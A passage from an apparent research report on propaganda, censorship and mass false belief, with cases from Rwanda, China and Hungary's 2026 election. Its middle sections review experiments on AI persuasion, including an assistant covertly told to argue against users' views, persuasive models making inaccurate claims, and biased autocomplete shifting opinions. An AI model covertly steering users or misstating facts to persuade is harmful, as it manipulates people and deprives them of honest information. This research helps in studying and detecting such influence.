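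Another objection is that a village with poor radio coverage on the map could still have many listeners. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, summarises a critique in the journal *Civil Wars* that makes this point. Rwandans often listened in groups and gathered where reception was good, and many worked on hillsides, where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militia member used to listen on the roof of his shop and then tell others what he had heard. The critique also found that a statistical model predicted violence almost equally well with or without data on reception. That is weaker evidence against radio's influence than it sounds, since a factor that caused a tenth of the violence might improve predictions only slightly.

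The most serious challenge comes from Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024), in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. Using what they consider more accurate measures of coverage and participation, they found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the number of people who took part. But violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. They suggest that the broadcasts helped assemble the first group of killers in a place, which was enough to start the genocide there.

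The figure of 51,000 is therefore doubtful, although the evidence for some effect is fairly good. Both Yanagizawa-Drott and Straus think the broadcasts mattered partly because listeners learned from them that the new government wanted Tutsis dead and would not punish anyone who killed them or took their property. Listeners could act on that information without coming to hate Tutsis.

### Censorship that leaves gaps

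A government that wants to control belief does not have to persuade anyone of anything if it can keep people from learning what would change their minds. In China, anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), a tool that disguises an internet connection, can get past the system that blocks foreign websites. Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that such gaps do not make censorship a failure. She divides it into three methods:

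- **Fear** is the threat of punishment for writing or reading something. Governments apply it mainly to journalists and activists, because threatening everyone would cause resentment and draw attention to whatever they wanted to hide.
- **Friction** makes information slower or more expensive to reach, for example by blocking a site, slowing it down or pushing it down the list of search results. People who badly want the information will still find it, but most won't bother.
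- **Flooding** buries information under other material, so that people have to search harder for it and may never notice that it exists.

Friction and flooding are also hard to recognise. A user whose page fails to load may blame the connection, and a reader who sees fifty cheerful posts about a national holiday has no reason to suspect they displaced news of a protest.

The best evidence on flooding comes from a leaked archive of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identifies almost 44,000 fabricated posts in the archive. The people who wrote them, nearly all government employees, hardly ever argued with the government's critics, although observers had assumed that people paid to write such posts spent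 their time doing so. Most of the posts praised China, its history or the Communist Party, and they came in bursts at moments when the government might have feared unrest. The paper estimates from this archive that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. This estimate is much less certain than the finding about what the posts contained, because it depends on how well one district represents the whole country.

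Making information harder to reach works only if people don't care enough to get it anyway. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving some of them free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of the students given access never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Free access alone had essentially no effect on what students knew or believed about politics.

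Chen and Yang gave other students the same access and, for four months, also paid them for correct answers to quizzes about news they could find in blocked outlets such as the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. These students began to read foreign news regularly and kept doing so after the payments stopped. They came to know more about censored events, trusted the government less and grew more pessimistic about China's economy. They also became more willing to say they would act on their views, for instance by taking their money out of the Chinese stock market.

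The students' low demand for news was therefore partly a product of censorship. People who have never read an uncensored newspaper can't easily tell what they are missing. Students passed only a little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained free access. The experiment's main weakness is that its participants attended elite universities. Other citizens might be less interested in foreign news or harder to convince.

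Censors can end this indifference by acting too abruptly. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China's government blocked Instagram overnight. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that millions of users got VPNs to keep using it. The VPNs also gave them access to everything else the government had blocked, and people who had mostly shared photographs began to read banned political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists on Twitter. Slowing Instagram gradually would probably have caused the government less trouble.

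### Why people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks most accounts of propaganda exaggerate its power. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people evolved to be careful about what others tell them, because anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. People compare a message with what they already know, assess the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When they lack good reasons to trust someone, they more often reject true information than accept false information. On this view, Nazi radio increased hostility in anti-Semitic districts because listeners took it as permission to act on beliefs they already held, and it failed elsewhere because it contradicted what people thought.

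Mercier adds that people often say they believe something without acting as if it were true. In 2016 a rumour spread that powerful people were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. Many Americans told pollsters they believed it, but hardly any acted as they would if they really thought children were captive in a nearby basement. One man did go there with a rifle, while others only left bad reviews online.

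Research on election campaigns also suggests that persuasion is difficult. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as letters, phone calls and doorstep visits. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero. Some campaigns changed minds when they contacted voters long before election day, but the effect had usually faded by the time people voted.

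Companies that sell persuasion have an interest in hiding such results. In the podcast interview *Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (Bateman and Wanless, 2025), the researcher Alicia Wanless says that marketing and political communication firms make promises about winning people over that may have little basis in reality. She still thinks people should be wary of technologies built to persuade, because nobody has settled how much persuasion is compatible with a free choice.

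This evidence does not transfer easily to a country where one actor controls most of the media. The experiments measure the effect of one more message, such as a candidate's letter, on American voters who have already heard from both parties and know which one they usually support. Centralised control changes the whole supply of messages, so NTV's effect on the Russian vote is a better guide to what such control can do.

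The checks Mercier describes also require other information to compare a report with, which most people lack when the news is about a distant war. People cannot be suspicious of a report they never see. Chen and Yang's students changed their minds when they read better evidence, so they were not gullible, but nothing had prompted them to look for it before. Mercier's argument is therefore stronger against the power of propaganda than against the power of censorship.

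### What people say and what they believe

Much official propaganda is so crude that it seems unlikely to convince anyone. Huang (2015) argues in *Propaganda as Signaling* that it can still serve the government by showing people how strong the state is, since only a strong state can fill every school and television channel with its slogans. In a survey of Chinese university students, those with more exposure to political education were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better able to keep control and were less willing to take part in dissent. Straus found something similar in Rwanda, where a minority of perpetrators told interviewers that the radio showed who had power and what the authorities wanted.

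People who fear a government have a reason to profess beliefs they don't hold. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, and in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he explains how it can keep an unpopular government in power. Public opposition becomes safer as more people join it, so everyone has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the government before that person will too.

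Suppose a society has ten people, all but one of whom privately dislike the government. One will protest even if nobody else does. Two more will join once 20 percent of the population is protesting, and the other six dissatisfied people will join at 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent. At first only one person protests, so nobody joins and the society looks 90 percent loyal. Now suppose that one of the two people who would have joined at 20 percent has a bad encounter with the police and will join at 10 percent instead. That brings the protest to 20 percent, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are in open revolt, even though hardly anyone's opinion of the government has changed.

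Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including those who brought it about. In "Now Out of Never" (1991) he cites a survey taken in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. It asked people whether they had expected, a year earlier, such a peaceful revolution. 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had come as a complete surprise.

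Preference falsification makes controlled societies look more persuaded than they are, and the size of the error varies. Researchers can estimate the error with a *list experiment*. They give half the respondents a list of three harmless statements, for example, and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as support for the government. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.2, about 70 percent agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has revealed their view of it.

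In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) found a much smaller gap in Russia, where list experiments in early 2015 put support for President Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, within 10 points of what people said openly. This suggests that in some authoritarian states, most citizens who say they support the government may mean it. However, list experiments can underestimate how many people hide their views if respondents don't trust that their answers are anonymous.

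Opinions that people only pretend to hold can become sincere over time. Kuran points out that when people keep their objections to themselves, others never hear the arguments. Those who remember the alternatives eventually die, and a later generation may accept the official view because they have never heard anyone contradict it, even if the controller failed to persuade their parents.

### Hungary in 2026

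Hungary's election of April 2026 tested media control in a country where people could still vote in secret. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for 16 years and won a two-thirds majority in parliament four times in a row. According to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026), his government controlled more than 80 percent of the media, in the most advanced system of media capture in the European Union.

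Much of this system depended on public money. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary’s media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election* reports that the state broadcaster received about 80 billion forints (€207 million) of public money in the first half of 2025. The government was also the country's biggest advertiser, and up to 90 percent of state advertising went to media that supported Fidesz. During the campaign, ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of a European security organisation, found clear bias in the media it monitored. It also noted that most campaign billboards carried messages from Fidesz, many attacking Ukraine, the European Union and the opposition party, Tisza.

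Fidesz lost heavily. With about 97 percent of returns processed, Tisza had 53.65 percent of the party-list vote and Fidesz 37.76 percent, according to BTA's *Tisza Party Wins Hungary Election with Constitutional Majority* (2026). Tisza was on course for 138 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution.

Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026), an analysis by a Budapest research institute, gives the economy as one of the main causes of the government's defeat. Most voters' living standards had fallen since late 2022, growth had stalled, and inflation had been the highest in the European Union. Hospitals, schools and transport had also deteriorated. People can observe all of this for themselves, and the models of group judgement suggest that a captured source has least power over such matters. A 2024 scandal over the pardon of a man who had helped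 to cover up child abuse also damaged Orbán's party, which presented itself as the defender of families.

Control of the media was also incomplete. Tóth argues in *Bad news for Orbán* (2026), written shortly before the vote, that Orbán never fully defeated the independent outlets and that their reports on corruption helped the opposition to rise. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, could reach voters directly on social media and on long tours of the country. Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (2026) reports that Magyar's posts in February and March averaged 2,325 shares, compared with about 1,000 for Orbán's. Shares show enthusiasm among existing supporters but not how many people changed their minds. Political Capital thinks the tours, which let voters meet politicians in person, did more for Tisza than the government's media did for Fidesz.

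The controllers may have deceived themselves as well. Political Capital reports that the defeat surprised even the regime's elite, who were trapped in an information bubble with their remaining supporters. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* calls this "self-disinformation". Kuran's theory would predict something like it, since people who hide their opinions from the government also keep it from knowing what they think.

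Media control may still have helped Fidesz in the 2026 election. The party won well over a third of the vote after years of falling living standards, and it lost by about 16 points, so favourable coverage could have gained it several points without changing the outcome. Fidesz had won easily in 2022 under the same media system, but by 2026 more people were dissatisfied and had a credible party to vote for. The result is weak evidence about countries where the government also controls the vote count. In Hungary, ODIHR criticised the unfair conditions of the campaign but found that the election offices worked professionally and that candidates could campaign freely.

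Some of the government's messages may have kept their influence after it lost power. Fidesz had campaigned for years against Ukraine, and Political Capital notes that Tisza also opposes faster European Union membership for Ukraine. Tisza may have its own reasons, but it may also have judged that voters who no longer believed Orbán about the economy still agreed with him about Ukraine, which most of them knew mainly from the news.

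## How well does automated persuasion work?

Unlike a broadcaster, which sends everyone the same message, an AI assistant can answer each person's objections in millions of conversations at once. Experiments show that AI systems can move people's opinions a good deal in conversations meant to persuade them. The effect was far smaller in the one long test where an assistant had to fit its arguments into everyday chats.

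*Overt persuasion* means arguing openly for a position, while *stealth persuasion* means slipping arguments into conversations about something else. A company or government that wanted to use an assistant to steer people without losing their trust would need stealth persuasion, but nearly all experiments so far have tested overt persuasion.

### Conversations meant to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. The statements covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

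The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by almost 12 points on the agreement scale. A 12-point shift might take someone from 40 to 52; it does not mean that 12 percent of people changed sides. When the researchers contacted participants from one experiment a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

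A model's persuasiveness doesn't depend only on its size, so the richest developers may not be the only ones able to build and use the most persuasive models. Ten times as much computing power in training made a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Training of this kind increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better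 instructions by up to 27 percent. A small group could therefore build a highly persuasive model cheaply, but unlike the owner of a popular assistant, it would still have to find people willing to talk to the model.

Personalising the arguments helped very little. Telling the model about a participant's views and background added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. One good set of arguments works about equally well on most people, so a controller would not need a file on every citizen. However, these tests gave the models only a few facts about each person, whereas a commercial assistant may remember months of private conversations.

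The two studies differ on whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it was, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for the newer GPT-4.5, compared with a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the British experiments, the model was most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. This instruction moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the study of human persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

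Many of these claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims as accurate, using software whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

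They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a system would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with roughly one in an average conversation in the experiments.

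The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. One model, when told to make up information, made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true, probably because few people can check 22 claims in nine minutes. A controller could therefore get most of the persuasive effect by choosing true facts that favour one side, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

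### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about policies, so elections are a harder test of automated persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

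Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that, in the United States, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for the candidate it favoured by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. American voters may have been harder to move because they had already heard a lot about both candidates.

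Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. In Canada and Poland, the corresponding differences for the four candidates ranged from 6 to 10 points. These figures compare groups persuaded in opposite directions, so they overstate the effect of either conversation alone. Comparing Americans' answers before and after a conversation shows a shift of 2.1 points toward Harris with the pro-Harris AI and 1.4 points toward Trump with the pro-Trump AI.

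Facts made the AI more persuasive here too. In Canada, a conversation with it raised the share of participants who would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. In all three countries, the models made more false claims when they argued for the candidate on the right, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

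Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, so even the American effects look large, although comparing experiments with different participants and methods can mislead. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison as part of two experiments with 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. AI conversations also raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement that other participants had seen in an earlier study.

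All four companies' models were more persuasive than the human advocates. Among the models, Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was generally the least. Telling the models to use information made Claude slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the British finding about facts may not hold for every model.

The comparison also gave the AI more time than the video, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The AI wrote a median of 614 words, and the participant had to reply. A human with ten minutes of a voter's attention might be as persuasive, but few campaigns could afford to send someone to every voter.

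### From opinions to actions

A controller may care more about what people do than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on subjects like nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed a petition, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it.

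Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. They also increased the amount of a cash bonus that participants gave to the organisation, but only by about 8 pence on average.

The researchers found no correlation between the effect on people's opinions and the effect on signatures, either across 15 combinations of models and instructions or across eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.

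Opinion changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. An assistant could therefore help one side without changing anyone's mind, by encouraging only that side's supporters to act. The American election experiment found a similar pattern. Among Harris supporters who were not already certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris AI rated their chance of voting about 5 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. A survey of political opinions would miss this kind of influence. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the results may not apply to actions that take longer or involve some risk.

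### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation and chose the subject. The closest test of a company secretly steering its users is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice chat and a phone app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could transfer their preferences from the assistant they already used, and spent four weeks getting used to the new one before the experiment began.

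In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, they added a hidden instruction telling the assistant to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The assistant could spend only a sentence or two on this, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the assistant without the instruction. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and everyone else chatted about autumn.

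The study tested persuasion on basic income, an issue on which people should have been easy to persuade. Most Americans have not thought much about it, and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. People who run AI companies have also shown an interest in it, so a company might plausibly want to promote it.

| | Stealth persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
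| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation would move someone in the middle of the group past about 14 percent of the others, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion would move them past about 1 percent. The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from chance. The figure of 1 percentage point is even less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point and no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

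### Why stealth worked so poorly

The assistant seldom had a chance to discuss basic income, which came up in only about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group's users had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. This almost doubled the share, but 40 percent of the group had still never seen a mention by the end.

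Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it was about 0.07 standard deviations for each of them, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Fading may explain another part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, whereas many users in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks before they were surveyed. Among users who had a suitable opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14. Recent openings did not occur at random, so this figure is only suggestive. Taken at face value, it would split the roughly tenfold gap into a factor of two for missing exposure, another two for fading, and about two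 and a half for everything else.

The remaining difference probably reflects how little the assistant said about basic income in the stealth conversations. Its sentences mentioning the topic totalled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repeated attempts did not seem to help. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

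Velez and colleagues did not test how long the open conversation's effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as the British effects did, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect.

In one of their earlier tests, during the practice weeks, the subject did come up, because they paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. They told the assistant to give some of these users a more positive view of social media. This shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant is therefore much more dangerous on subjects that people bring up themselves.

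People rarely ask Claude about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for advice on how to vote. At the 0.51 percent rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of discussing elections or voting within eight weeks, if every conversation were equally likely to concern them. But one conversation may be enough to affect a vote, especially in a local contest.

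### Whether users notice

Even with this restrained instruction, users in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or continue using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would face a dilemma, because an assistant that argued more often or more forcefully would persuade more people, but users would notice more easily. Outside auditors would also detect it more easily.

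Noticing matters because suspicion makes people harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed one of their mistaken economic beliefs with ChatGPT. ChatGPT persuaded people less when a short message had told them it was biased against their side.

However, the commercial penalty in the eight-week experiment was small. Users in the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. They were less willing to continue using it, but this was only measured by a survey. The risk of losing customers also matters only if they have an alternative, so it would not deter a government that licensed every assistant in the country, or a group of companies whose assistants all gave the same slant.

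Velez and colleagues expect even weaker effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. They also list reasons why a determined company might have a larger effect. They changed only the assistant's instructions. They did not train it to persuade, although the British experiments found that such training helps, or make it draw on biased sources. Its users had used it for only a month and had agreed to take part in a study that might show them persuasive material.

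### Writing assistance

An AI writing assistant can promote a view on a subject the user has already chosen to write about. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, reports experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues. These included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some participants had an AI tool whose suggestions for finishing their sentences favoured one side.

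Afterwards, users' opinions had moved towards the AI tool's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by a news aggregator, reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If that figure is right, biased suggestions moved people about as far as the open conversation about basic income did.

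Biased suggestions also had a stronger effect than finished arguments, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, and warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. By contrast, a warning had weakened persuasion by ChatGPT. People may have less reason to guard against sentences they regard as their own than against a speaker they think is hostile.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how AI suggestions influence what people write. They showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed records of 1,291 sessions. A suggestion typically appeared after the writer had paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what they thought. Writers then judged the suggestion and built on it instead of searching their own memory. Topics the AI suggested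 were likely to appear in the final essay even when the writer had not accepted the suggested wording. Writers still felt in full control because they could change anything.

People who can edit what an AI writes for them may seldom do so. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people to write a paragraph giving their political opinion, then to edit an AI version until it reflected their view. Writers changed the AI version only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. Readers who did not know which version was which thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme and more confident opinions.

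This study measured a side effect of ordinary AI products, since no one had instructed the models to take a side. On a 100-point scale, readers moved 1.4 points further towards the opinion in an AI-assisted paragraph than towards the opinion in a human paragraph. The gap was 2.9 points when the AI version gave a very different impression from the writer's own, and there was no significant gap when the impression was similar. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT generally distorted the impression in the same direction.

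Developers have little reason to stop their models from exaggerating writers' positions. Telling a model to preserve the writer's position did not help. Choosing the least distorted of several drafts cut the exaggeration by about half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 59 to 49 percent. Writers disliked appearing more extreme but liked appearing clearer and more confident, and drafts that had one effect tended to have the other.

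AI writing tools may be the most promising way to persuade people without their noticing, although these studies also told participants what to write about. Nobody has shown how often people choose to use AI to write about politics, or whether the resulting changes in their opinions last.

### What one percentage point does in an election

Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and No leads by 5.02 million votes to 4.98 million, a margin of 40,000 votes or 0.4 percentage points. A company that wants Yes to win steers its AI assistant to favour Yes. The assistant is used by 44 percent of voters, the same share as American adults who use ChatGPT, including about 2.2 million No voters. If 1 percent of those No voters change their minds, No loses 22,000 votes and Yes gains 22,000. The margin therefore changes by 44,000, and Yes wins by about 4,000.

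In a close contest about half the voters are on each side, so a simple rule gives the largest lead that steering could overturn:

largest lead ≈ share of voters who use the assistant × share of opposing users who switch

| Opposing users who switch | If 10% of voters use the assistant | If 44% of voters use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the stealth estimate) | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 3.7% (the top of its range) | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
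| 21% (one open conversation) | 2.1 points | 9.2 points |

Stealth persuasion as strong as Velez and colleagues measured could decide a very close vote but not an ordinary one, and the true effect might be zero. The last row assumes that every user has an open argument with the assistant just before voting, which no company could arrange in secret. The table also assumes that nobody steers a rival assistant the other way and that the 1-point estimate for a little-discussed policy applies to an election, though Velez and colleagues think the effect would be smaller in an election.

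### Years of exposure and control of many sources

No experiment has followed people through years of steering. The averaging models predict that even a weak slant builds up over time if nothing counters it. The weekly surveys on basic income showed no build-up, but eight weeks is short, and the participants kept hearing from friends, newspapers and other AI assistants. The effect might build up over years of exposure, or people might get used to the message and ignore it.

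Experiments of this kind also change one source and leave the rest of society unchanged. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show what would happen if an assistant steered everyone at once. Users would repeat its arguments to each other, and some would put them in articles that other people read. In the simulations of AI-edited posts, such repetition multiplied a small bias. Randomly assigning individual users to groups can't measure this spread well, because people in the comparison group would hear the same arguments from their friends.

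The experiments also tested AI systems that add arguments, whereas someone who controlled many sources could remove them. An assistant that never mentioned a scandal would not need a chance to raise the subject, and users would have nothing to notice. The experiment with Chinese students suggests that omission can work for a long time, but nobody has yet tested this with AI assistants.

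## How could mass false belief lead to catastrophe?

A false belief becomes catastrophic when it leads people into a deadly mistake or keeps them from correcting one. Hate radio in Rwanda may have helped to start a genocide in this way. A population can also believe something false for years without disaster. Argentina's false inflation figures raised the government's borrowing costs and hid poverty, but they did not ruin the country. There are four more general pathways from false belief to catastrophe, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

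| Pathway | What has happened | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers believe false reports from their own officials | Inflated harvest figures accompanied China's famine of 1959 to 1961 | How many of the deaths the figures caused |
| A society fails to respond to an emergency | Riots, a run on a solvent bank, a delayed evacuation | The collapse of a whole country's banks or courts |
| A false claim turns a crisis into a war | Conventional war | Nuclear war |
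| A regime removes the means of correcting it | Regimes that lasted for decades | A regime that lasts indefinitely |

### Rulers deceived by their own officials

China's Great Famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). The state controlled all food. It had banned private grain stores and markets, and peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move away. After each autumn harvest, the state took grain to feed the cities, export and keep in reserve. If a village's harvest failed, only the state could help, and it first had to know about the failure.

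The famine came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. Officials reported far more grain than peasants had grown. In 1959 the harvest fell by about 15 percent per person, yet the state took a larger share of it than the year before. Village stores ran out early in 1960. The government began to respond systematically only that summer, after many of the victims had died, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside.

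China's leaders later blamed local officials, saying that inflated harvest reports had led the state to take too much grain. Meng and colleagues show that this convenient explanation is incomplete. Even after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had enough grain for about 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times what they estimate people needed to stay alive. People starved because the grain was very unevenly distributed, and death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person.

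The researchers attribute this pattern to rigid quotas, which the state set in advance from past harvests. Suppose the state wants to leave each person 200 kilograms of grain. It expects a rich region to grow 300 kilograms per person and sets a quota of 100, and it expects a poor region to grow 220 and sets a quota of 20. If both harvests are 20 percent smaller than expected, the rich region grows 240 kilograms and keeps 140, while the poor region grows 176 and keeps 156. The region that grew more food has less to eat, although nobody has lied. If the rich region's officials had also promised a harvest of 350 kilograms, the state would have taken 150 and left 90.

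Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid grain quotas explain 32 to 43 percent of the deaths in China's Great Famine. Another study, which they cite, attributes about 16 percent to the political radicalism of provincial leaders. Neither estimate isolates the effect of false reports. But rigid quotas are much more dangerous when bad news travels slowly, and in 1959 delivering bad news was dangerous. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a letter to Mao, who dismissed him and began a purge of people with similar views. The state collected its disastrous quotas a few months later.

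The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report where people are going hungry, and elections give the government a reason to act. Sen thought China lacked both protections during its famine of 1958–61. At the height of the famine, he wrote, China's leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. A ruler who deceives the public may therefore be unable to get accurate figures, because frightened officials also lie to the ruler.

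Critics of Sen's argument point to cases such as Malawi, where hundreds and perhaps thousands of people starved in 2002, eight years after its first multiparty elections in decades. Sen's defenders can reply that Malawi's democracy was not working well or that the death toll was too small for a famine, but these replies make his claim harder to test. Alex de Waal argued in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that a free press and elections prevent famine only where the public treats famine as a political scandal. Sen acknowledged that India's free press had done much less about everyday malnutrition, which kills more gradually.

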